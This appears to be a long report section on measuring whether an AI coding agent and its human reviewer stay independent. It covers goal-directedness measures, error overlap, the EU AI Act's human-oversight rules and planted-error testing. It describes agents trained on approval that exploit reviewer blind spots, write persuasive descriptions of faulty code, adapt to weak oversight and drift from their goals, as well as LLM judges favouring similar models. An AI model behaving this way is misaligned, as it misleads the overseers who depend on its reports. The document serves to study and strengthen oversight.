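The proportion of good changes in the test set also affects the result. If 90% were good, the early reviewer would give correct verdicts on 93.5% of the changes and accept 87.5%. The scores would be 0.45 for "correct verdict" and 0.32 for "acceptance", so both goals would seem to fit. Ordinary work may well contain mostly good changes, so the test set needs plenty of bad ones.

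Averaging can hide a change of goal. Suppose the reviewer judges half of the test set in the morning, as accurately as at the start of the year, and the other half in the afternoon, as poorly as at the end of the year. Over the whole day, 72.5% of the verdicts are correct and 72.5% are acceptances, so each goal scores only 0.10. Scoring the morning and the afternoon separately would reveal the change. Orseau and colleagues described a similar case, in which the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A device model explained this path better than a model of an agent with a fixed goal, but a model of an agent that could switch goals explained it best.

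MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour only in the circumstances tested. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from goals that happen to fit the behaviour, but leave this to future work.

### The objection that goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that any score of this kind measures only how well a formal model fits the system, not an objective property. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The early reviewer's verdicts might likewise serve working software, a good result in the next audit, or a month without complaints.

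Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in one grid, each observing the other's decisions. They argue that the calculation becomes intractable unless the modeller makes strong assumptions about how the mice reason, because each mouse's reasoning can depend on the other's. For example, a mouse that sees the other move away from the cheese has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

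The same difficulty arises when a reviewer and an agent adapt to each other. Treating the verdict as the pair's own decision avoids the difficulty but assumes that the pair can be analysed as one decision-maker, so the score cannot be evidence for that assumption.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference. The frame determines where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, and what counts as a meaningful goal or as adapting. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can be part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Without some standard for meaningful goals, one could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° wants the room at 20°, or that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock.

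*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) presents a mathematical framework in which every system behaves as if it had some combination of goals and beliefs, though the combination may be trivial. An assessor therefore learns nothing about the pair just by finding a goal that fits it.

Even so, some models predict better than others. Once the assessor has fixed the test set, the decision and the goals to compare, the early verdicts fit the goal "correct verdict" much better than "acceptance", and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same answer. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power may also help in choosing the frame.

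Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, adapts a thought experiment from physics. A demon controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. An observer who does not know about the demon can say that the gas wants to gather on the left, and will predict its behaviour well. But if the demon does not work on weekends, the prediction fails every Saturday, and a model that includes the demon's schedule predicts better.

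The assessor can look for a similar failure when someone else fills in for the regular reviewer during a holiday. If the replacement rejects most of the bad changes, a model that includes each reviewer's habits will predict the verdicts better than one in which the pair's only goal is to get changes accepted.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Even when prediction improves, several goals may still fit the behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that different beliefs can imply the same behaviour in every situation of interest, and that there may be no fact about which of them a system has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that observing an AI can narrow down its beliefs and future actions but cannot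 determine them uniquely.

Someone assessing oversight can tolerate some of this ambiguity. If wanting working software and wanting a good audit would lead the early reviewer to the same verdicts on bad code, it matters little which goal the reviewer has. But the verdicts could differ if the audit stopped, so the test should include that situation and any other where the remaining goals would lead to different verdicts.

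### Measuring goals in language models

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure only in a small simulated grid. It is simple to apply to a person's verdicts because there are two options, but harder to apply to a coding agent, which chooses among an enormous number of possible programs. Researchers have tried several other approaches for language models.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate a model's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after taking as many imprecise measurements of the blocks as it liked. They first tested how accurately the model could measure a block when it had nothing else to do. From this they calculated how tall its towers would be if it made full use of that ability. Their score is

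(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model fully uses its ability, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Most of the eight models fell short of 1. They took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but the method is still useful.

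It addresses whether poor verdicts reflect a lack of effort or a lack of skill, which MEG leaves open. Suppose the reviewer would judge 90% of changes correctly if given plenty of time for each. In the later year, when 57.5% of the verdicts are correct, the score is (57.5 − 50)/(90 − 50) ≈ 0.19, so the reviewer is making little use of their ability. If the reviewer could manage only 60% even with plenty of time, the score would be 0.75, and most of the problem would be lack of skill.

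Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They note that training may have given it other goals, such as keeping answers short. A coding agent that had learned to seek acceptance might get a low score for writing good software, but no one could tell from the score that seeking acceptance was the reason.

Looking inside the model might help. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier on the internal activity of language models to detect whether training had scored them on a single token (a word or part of one) or on every token. They took single-token training as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' parameters could not identify which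 task each had learned. Those networks were much simpler than a language model, so the result casts doubt on the approach but doesn't prove that it cannot work.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid, and found that its internal activity contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's. Its moves were broadly consistent with that map. A model can represent where a goal is without aiming to reach it, but the map can help distinguish a model that is mistaken about its surroundings from one that is heading somewhere else.

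Their behavioural tests also showed that a key could distract the model when it had no use for it. The model always collected the key when it needed it to open a door. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A coding agent might similarly keep working to pass a test that is no longer relevant to its task. An assessor could mistake this for a settled goal of passing tests, when the agent is only responding to something that usually matters.

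An agent may also drift from its goal during a long session. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree. A score measured early in a session may therefore not hold later.

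There is still no agreed measure of which goal a pair's decisions serve. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* invited mathematicians to find definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has them. The experiments on language models all tested an AI without an overseer, so an assessor who scores a reviewer and a coding agent together can't compare the result with published scores for similar pairs.

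## How much a dependent overseer weakens the check

An assessor who cannot determine which goal the pair pursues can still work out how many errors get past the pair. That number depends on how often the overseer and the AI are wrong about the same changes. An overseer is independent if the AI they are checking does not cause their errors.

### Errors that get past both

Suppose 10% of the coding agent's changes are bad and the reviewer misses 20% of the bad ones. Then 2% of all changes are bad and accepted (10% × 20%). Now suppose the reviewer copies the agent's view three times in four and otherwise judges as before. The agent submits only changes it rates as good, so copying its view means accepting. The reviewer now misses

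0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80

of the bad changes, and 8% of all changes are bad and accepted. With no reviewer at all, the figure would be 10%.

Better judgement would hardly help this reviewer. Even if they caught every fault when judging for themselves, 7.5% of all changes would still be bad and accepted. If they copied one time in four instead of three times in four, the figure would fall to 4% with no improvement in skill.

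Copying also reduces wrongful rejections. A reviewer who used to accept 95% of good changes would now accept 98.75% (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.95). The reviewer in the original example still accepted 95% after a year, so copying alone does not explain that case.

A reviewer whose judgement hasn't changed can let through just as many bad changes. In the earlier calculation of how training exploits a blind spot, about a tenth of the agent's changes were still bad after training and the reviewer accepted 80% of those, so bad changes that got through again made up 8% of the total. But the two problems need different remedies. If the problem is copying, a colleague who judges the accepted changes separately and misses 20% of the bad ones would cut the 8% to 1.6%. If it is a blind spot for rare inputs and the colleague shares it, about 7% would still get through.

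These calculations therefore need a miss rate measured on the agent's own faults, because a reviewer who catches four-fifths of the bugs that human colleagues write may catch a much smaller share of the agent's.

### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. If each of two pumps fails to start 1% of the time, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail together 0.01% of the time. But a flood or a shared power cut can stop both pumps at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The simplest model of this, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both. If *Q* is one pump's chance of failing, the chance that both fail is

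β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)².

With *Q* at 1% and β at 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.008%, about 11 times the figure for unrelated failures. A third pump would lower it only to about 0.1%, because the shared causes would stop that one too. Extra reviewers who all read the same summary from the agent are like extra pumps on the same power supply.

Engineers therefore try to make backups different from one another, for instance by putting the pumps in separate rooms and driving one with electricity and the other with steam. The reviewer's equivalent is evidence the agent did not produce, such as a customer's report or tests someone else wrote.

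The pump comparison understates the difficulty because training on approval favours the faults that the reviewer misses, whereas floods do not become more likely when both pumps are vulnerable to them. The shared fraction of errors can therefore grow over time, so an assessor cannot measure it once and treat it as fixed.

### Simulated groups that communicate too early

People who exchange views can correct each other, but they can also settle on a shared mistake. *The social organization of distributed cognition* (Hutchins, 1991) and his later book *Cognition in the Wild* examine how groups distribute their thinking. In the book, he simulated communities of neural networks that each interpret the same situation.

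Smart, Sycara and Richardson, in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model*, describe the type of network he used. Its nodes can stand for beliefs, and linked beliefs strengthen each other if they are compatible and weaken each other if they are not. Activity spreads along the links until the network settles on a set of beliefs that fit together reasonably well.

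Even an isolated network shows confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against an early interpretation. Hutchins found that the interpretation a network reaches depends on how its beliefs are linked, what evidence it receives and which beliefs are active at the start. Networks that differ in any of these are likely to reach different interpretations, as long as they do not communicate too much.

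He then let the networks influence each other and restarted the community several times, making the networks more persuasive each time. They moved towards an interpretation faster and in groups, and after reaching it they responded only a little to further evidence. Smart and colleagues report that when the networks communicated from the outset, the community was usually more biased than isolated networks were. Each network had to fit its beliefs to those of the others as well as to the evidence, and often gave the evidence too little weight.

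A reviewer who reads the agent's summary before the code starts from the agent's expectations and loses some of the independence that would help them catch its mistakes. If they then look only at the files the summary mentions, they also share the agent's evidence. A reviewer who learned the program mainly from the agent's explanations may even connect the facts in the same way.

Communication was more useful when Hutchins gave one network the authority to decide for the whole group. If the other networks could not communicate with it, the group's decision was that network's own, however many alternatives the others had explored. He compares this to a ship collision in which someone aboard had interpreted the situation correctly, but the interpretation never reached the person in charge. When the deciding network received input from all the others, and they did not communicate with one another,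 its interpretation followed the overall weight of their evidence and could even change.

A reviewer could likewise consult the agent, an automated checker and a colleague before deciding, as long as those three have not influenced one another. The agent's code, summary and tests would together count as only one source.

Gavetti and Warglien (2015) built on Hutchins's design in *A Model of Collective Interpretation* to find out how much group members should heed each other. Each simulated member remembers past situations as patterns of features and decides whether a feature is present by adding up the support for it. The sum includes other members' opinions, multiplied by a weight that represents "heed". For example, suppose a member's own memory and observations support a feature with strength 3, and two colleagues each deny it with strength 1. The member keeps its view if the weight on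 each colleague's opinion is below 1.5 and gives it up if the weight is higher.

Groups' accuracy rose with heed up to a point and then fell. Too much heed was especially harmful in ambiguous situations, because an early misreading spread easily. Groups needed more heed in novel situations, because no single member's memories were enough to recognise them. A reviewer may therefore have good reason to listen closely to the agent about an unfamiliar programming library, but that is also where the reviewer is least able to tell whether the agent is right.

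In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a review of Hutchins's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the simulated networks "really do nothing for the argument". Networks built to adjust to each other can hardly avoid converging, so the simulations show how a shared error could take hold but not how often it does. The networks also differ from a reviewer, who can run another test when they doubt an interpretation. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that their own related model leaves out people's active search for more evidence.

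### Measuring how far errors overlap

Two judges may agree most of the time just because both are usually right. A measure called error consistency corrects for this. Let *c*obs be the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong, and *c*exp the share one would expect by chance, given how accurate each of them is. Error consistency is

*k* = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp).

A score of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that the two are always right or wrong together. Researchers developed the score to compare image-recognition programs with people, so it also suits comparing a human reviewer with a coding agent.

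In the calculation with copying, the agent rates every change it submits as good and is right about 90% of them. The table also includes the reviewer, who at first accepts 95% of good changes and 20% of bad ones.

| | Reviewer's accuracy | *c*obs | *c*exp | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges every change | 93.5% | 87.5% | 84.8% | 0.18 |
| Reviewer copies three times in four | 90.9% | 96.9% | 82.7% | 0.82 |

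The reviewer's accuracy falls by less than three percentage points, while the overlap in errors rises more than fourfold. A company that tracked only accuracy could lose most of its check without noticing, because the copied verdicts are right whenever the agent is.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted the measure to language models. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores confidence. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ although the models are almost identical. The new measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula for *k* but redefines its terms. Observed agreement becomes

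*c*obs = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*),

where *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the two models give to option *o*. This is how often the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement assumes that each model gives the correct option its usual average probability and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones.

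Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study language models as judges. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered multiple-choice versions, which measured their actual accuracy and how closely their errors matched each judge's. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves (average correlation 0.84). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its family as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice test (51% against 41%).

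More accurate models also tend to resemble good judges, which explains part of the correlation. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. The remaining favouritism could arise without any preference for similar models, because a judge that shares a model's mistaken belief will mark the mistake as correct.

This weakens the case for having one AI model review another's code. Excluding the agent's own model as reviewer is not enough if the replacement makes the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Their judges date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

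Differences also helped in training. Across 12 pairs of models, a stronger model trained on a weaker one's answers improved more on tasks where the two differed more. If this also holds for human feedback, an overseer who comes to think like the agent has less to teach it.

### People who see the AI's answer

An overseer usually sees the AI's answer before forming their own. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, in which people could consult a chatbot at any time, gives a rough idea of when a person with a chatbot would outperform both the person and the chatbot alone. If the chatbot is right a share *p* of the time, and people use it the same way whatever its accuracy, they will be right

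31.5% + 39.5% × *p*

of the time. The first figure is their accuracy when the chatbot is wrong, and the second is what they gain when it is right. They beat people working alone only when *p* is above the 36% calculated earlier, and they beat the chatbot only when *p* is below about 52%. With a chatbot that was right 80% of the time, people would be right about 63% of the time, well below the chatbot's own score.

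Other experiments support this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations also tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. Those experiments predate current coding agents, which may be better than their reviewers at more of the work.

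Average accuracy is a poor test of an overseer, though. Suppose 10% of changes are bad, and a reviewer catches only 40% of those while rejecting 5% of the good ones. This reviewer is right 89.5% of the time, slightly less than the 90% achieved by accepting everything. But they reduce the bad changes that get through from 10% to 6% of all changes, which could be well worth the delay to some good ones. To judge an overseer's usefulness, an assessor has to count the errors the overseer stops and weight each by the harm it would have done.

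### What auditors count as a threat to independence

Financial auditors have explicit independence rules because investors rely on their opinion of accounts that someone else prepared. The international code of ethics for accountants lists five threats: self-interest, self-review, familiarity, advocacy and intimidation. The first three apply most directly to a reviewer who works with a coding agent.

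A self-review threat arises when auditors evaluate work that they or their firm did earlier. A code reviewer faces the same threat after planning a change with an AI agent or writing part of the code. They may judge the result fairly but overlook a mistake in the plan because the plan still seems reasonable to them.

Familiarity means that a long or close relationship makes the auditor too accepting of the client's work. The code limits the lead partner on a listed company's audit to seven years, followed by a five-year break. A reviewer can become just as familiar with one agent, and switching to a new version of the model may not remove that familiarity if the new version keeps the same style and weaknesses.

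Self-interest includes any financial or other interest that could distort an auditor's judgement. If a company rates its reviewer on how many changes the team releases, every rejection counts against the reviewer. The reviewer and an agent rewarded for accepted changes then both benefit from acceptance, but this shared interest does not make them one agent.

Relying on the agent's summaries does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Auditing standards treat it mainly as a question of evidence, and generally regard evidence from an independent outside source as more reliable than evidence from the client. An honest reviewer with no stake in the result could pass every test of independence from the agent and still repeat its mistakes because they had read only its account. Auditors' independence rules cover reasons why someone might not want to object, so an assessor of AI oversight also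 has to check whether the overseer would know when to object.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call human oversight under Article 14 a central safeguard for high-risk AI. The Article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseer to:

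- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

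None of this sets a maximum rate of missed errors or requires the overseer's errors to be independent of the system's. The copying reviewer could understand the agent, know about automation bias and have a working stop button, and still miss 80% of the bad changes. Article 14 comes closest to requiring independence in its rule for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. But two people working separately may still make the same mistake if the system shows both the same misleading pair of photographs.

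The Act covers AI in uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, as well as safety components of certain products. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk merely because it writes software. The Act as adopted in 2024 set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. When Article 14 starts to apply therefore depends on the Act's current amended text.

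Baum and colleagues doubt that checking actions one by one can work for AI agents. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Approving each reply would defeat the agent's purpose, but a leader who only occasionally looked at overall patterns could miss a breach of confidentiality. They propose that the leader write down rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then inspect the results and revise the rules. They consider this arguably compatible with Article 14.

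Writing the rules first helps keep the overseer independent, because the agent's output on a task cannot influence a standard that the overseer set before seeing it. That independence may weaken each time the overseer revises the rules. Baum and colleagues would have the overseer review logs and the agent's own justifications for its choices, and a persuasive justification could lead the overseer to relax a rule that was right.

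### The case for close collaboration

Too much distance also weakens oversight. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that people control AI better as members of a team than as supervisors outside it. Like Bainbridge, they say that a supervisor who only watches loses skill and awareness. They add that organisations may respond by automating more, which makes the problem worse.

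Tsamados and colleagues draw much of their evidence from military and industrial accidents. The US Army's Patriot missile system has fired on friendly forces and reported targets that did not exist. An investigation found gaps in training and procedures, and the Army acknowledged that operators commonly lost awareness of what was in the air. In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the Air France flight from Rio to Paris, the operators could neither identify the cause of the failure nor work out how to respond. These cases show that an overseer can be detached from a system and still be a poor check on it, though they do not show that closer teamwork would have prevented the accidents. Tsamados and colleagues also warn that people tend to trust a system more the longer it performs well.

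The reviewer's knowledge and independence can be weighed against each other in the same calculation as before. Suppose a detached reviewer, who does not know the project well, misses half of the bad changes. A close collaborator misses only 10% when judging for themselves, but sometimes copies the agent. If the collaborator copies a share *c* of the time, they miss

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.10

of the bad changes. They are the better check as long as *c* is below about 44%. An assessor who wants to keep the collaborator at a distance therefore needs evidence about how much they copy, as well as about how closely they work with the agent.

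A company may be able to use both reviewers. If the collaborator copies half the time, they miss 55% of bad changes, slightly more than the detached reviewer does. But if their errors are unrelated and either can reject a change, 27.5% of bad changes get past both. The detached reviewer would have to judge the code before hearing the collaborator's opinion, because a reviewer who simply trusts the collaborator adds nothing.

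## Detecting that the overseer no longer judges independently

To work out how many errors get past a reviewer, an assessor needs to know what share the reviewer misses now. Ordinary records do not contain that number, because nobody logs a fault that everyone overlooked. The reviewer may not know it either, so the assessor has to test the reviewer as well as ask. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks did not catch. The participants found and fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

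### A monitoring procedure

1. Measure how well the reviewer judges changes without the AI, ideally before they start working with it.
2. For a random sample of ordinary changes, record the reviewer's verdict before showing them the agent's summary and test results.
3. Plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches.
4. Have outsiders review a sample of changes without knowing what the reviewer or the agent thought of them.
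5. Repeat this every few months, and after each new version of the agent.

Without a baseline, an assessor cannot tell whether the reviewer's checking has declined or was always weak. The baseline has to include good changes as well as bad ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault. If the reviewer has already used the agent for a year, the assessor can test similar people who have not used it, but this comparison is weaker because they may have differed from the reviewer all along.

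Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording verdicts in advance because it prevents anchoring and leaves a record for later analysis. Suppose the reviewer judges 100 changes this way and reverses 20 verdicts after reading the agent's summary. The summary is helping if 16 of the reversals correct a mistake, but the reviewer defers too readily if 16 of them replace a right verdict with a wrong one. The method misses slower influence, because a reviewer who has gradually adopted the agent's taste will reach the agent's verdict without seeing it.

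Planted errors should resemble the agent's own mistakes, so past failures are a good source. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and stop any that the reviewer accepts from reaching customers. The agent's developers must also leave them out of the training data, or the agent could be rewarded for faults that the assessor wrote. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests a similar test for AI decisions about people. Its *Human review* lists "mystery shopping", in which testers supply deliberately misleading information to check that the human reviewer's input is meaningful.

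Outsiders can find faults that nobody thought to plant. Their sample should include changes the reviewer rejected, so that they can find wrongful rejections as well as missed faults. They should not see the agent's summary.

### Lost discrimination or mere leniency

The reviewer in the running example rejected 80% of bad changes at first and 20% a year later. They may have become worse at recognising bad changes, or they may recognise them as well as before but be more reluctant to reject any change. Signal detection theory, which is used to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two explanations.

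The theory assumes that each change gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of good changes form a bell curve around a low average, and impressions of bad changes form a bell curve of equal width around a higher one. The reviewer rejects anything above a certain threshold. The discrimination score, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

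d′ = *z*(share of bad changes rejected) − *z*(share of good changes rejected).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. A reviewer who cannot tell good changes from bad ones scores 0.

At first, the reviewer rejected 80% of bad changes and 5% of good ones, so their d′, which measures how well they distinguish bad changes from good ones, was 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. A year later, they rejected 20% of bad changes and still 5% of good ones, so their d′ was −0.84 + 1.64, or about 0.8.

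A reviewer who only became more lenient would raise the threshold for rejection and reject fewer changes, both good and bad. If d′ stayed at its original value and the reviewer's rejection rate for bad changes fell to 20%, they would reject only about one good change in 2,300.

| | Bad changes rejected | Good changes rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| A year later | 20% | 5% | 0.8 |
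| If the reviewer had only become more lenient | 20% | 0.04% | 2.5 |

The actual reviewer still rejects one good change in 20, but their rejections now depend much less on quality.

The bell curves may differ in width. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that screeners' impressions of harmless bags seem to vary less than their impressions of bags with a threat, with a standard deviation about 0.6 times as large. A related score, *d*a, allows for unequal widths. With a ratio of 0.6, the reviewer's *d*a falls from 2.2 to 0.2, so the conclusion would be the same, although the right ratio for code may be different.

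The score would also fall if the errors had become harder to see. The assessor can rule this out by planting equally difficult errors each time. This takes some care, because difficulty can vary widely between tasks. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who fixed the hidden error ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. As a precaution, the assessor can prepare two sets of errors and give half of the reviewers one set first and the other half the other set first.

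### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the reviewer misses 40 of 50 planted errors. The best estimate of the true miss rate is 80%, but chance could have moved the count up or down. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from 67% to 89%. If the same reviewer missed 10 of 50 at the baseline, the interval for the baseline rate runs from 11% to 33%. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the change.

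If the 5% rejection rate for good changes were exact, d′ would lie between 2.1 and 2.9 at the baseline and between 0.4 and 1.2 a year later. But that rate is also uncertain, because five wrongful rejections among 100 good changes are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 11%.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer misses planted errors. Eight misses out of 10 would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere between 49% and 94%. A reviewer who handles 20 changes a day, one of them with a planted error, needs ten weeks to see 50 planted errors.

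### Varying quality and presentation separately

Planted errors can show that a reviewer misses faults, but not what the reviewer responds to instead. An assessor can find out by preparing a sound and a faulty version of each change, and writing a plain and a persuasive description of each version. The reviewer sees only one of the four combinations for each change, chosen at random.

The persuasive description should be the kind that training has taught the agent to write. The developers could take one copy of the agent from before training on approvals and one from after, and have both describe the same code. If the agent has also learned a style of code that reviewers like, the two copies could write programs that look different but behave identically.

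The table shows invented acceptance rates for three reviewers. The effect of quality is the average difference in acceptance rate between sound and faulty code, and the effect of presentation is the average difference between persuasive and plain descriptions, both in percentage points.

| Reviewer | Sound, persuasive | Sound, plain | Faulty, persuasive | Faulty, plain | Effect of quality | Effect of presentation |
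|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 93% | 20% | 18% | 75 | 2 |
| Inattentive | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% | 15 | 0 |
| Absorbed | 95% | 40% | 80% | 25% | 15 | 55 |

The inattentive and absorbed reviewers accept the same shares of persuasively described work, so their ordinary records will look alike if the agent always writes persuasively. They differ only on plainly described work, which the inattentive reviewer accepts just as readily, while the absorbed reviewer rejects most of it, including most of the sound code.

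With 50 changes in each combination, the margin of error on the effect of presentation is at most about 14 points, so the test can detect an effect of 55 points but could miss a small one.

Even a sensible reviewer can be strongly influenced by presentation, because in ordinary work a clear description may be a sign of good code, and the reviewer may have learned to use it. The test deliberately breaks that connection, so it indicates what would happen if training taught the agent to describe bad code well.

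An interface can make reviewers more confident without making their judgments more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelt out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The time saved is useful, but a company that judged the interface by its users' confidence would have overestimated its benefit.

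### Signs in ordinary work

Tests take time, so a company may prefer to watch for changes in how the reviewer behaves. Mitchell and colleagues list several signs of weakening oversight, though each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it is worrying | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or do not get longer when the work is more complex | The reviewer may be skimming | The reviewer now knows the program well |
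| The reviewer overrules the agent less often | The reviewer may be giving in | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| The reviewer asks for less evidence when the stakes rise | The reviewer may have stopped looking for problems | The agent now supplies the evidence without being asked |
| The agent's output becomes more confident and easier to skim as the reviewer tires | The agent may be adapting to weak oversight | The reviewer asked for shorter summaries late in the day |

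Mitchell and colleagues propose these signs but do not test them. Dissanayake and colleagues provide some evidence about review time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the mistake, so the difference overstates how much longer people needed to notice it.

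Other records of behaviour were less useful. People who caught the mistake spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Anyone who measured engagement by keystrokes would have missed this. Eye movements were not a reliable guide, and heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish people who caught the mistake from those who didn't.

Self-reports were somewhat informative when people were asked how much effort they put in. Sixteen participants caught one hidden mistake and missed another. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the mistake. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. An assessor can therefore compare a reviewer's rating with that reviewer's usual rating, but should not use ratings to compare reviewers.

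These were short laboratory tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that research in real settings is only beginning. A sudden change in any of these signs is a good reason to run the next round of planted errors early.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have far more experience with planted errors than software companies do. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious and learns at once whether the threat was planted.

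In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener will find 90% of real threats.

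Comparing screeners with one another took many images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Averaged over the four years, each screener had to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual. At one planted error a day, a code reviewer would need about ten months to see 214 errors. Ten weeks of testing can reveal a fall in detection rate from 80% to 20%, but it cannot fairly rank reviewers who differ only a little.

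Some of the planted images looked fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. The damage may be limited, since *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visual flaws in one image in six and only a small effect on detection.

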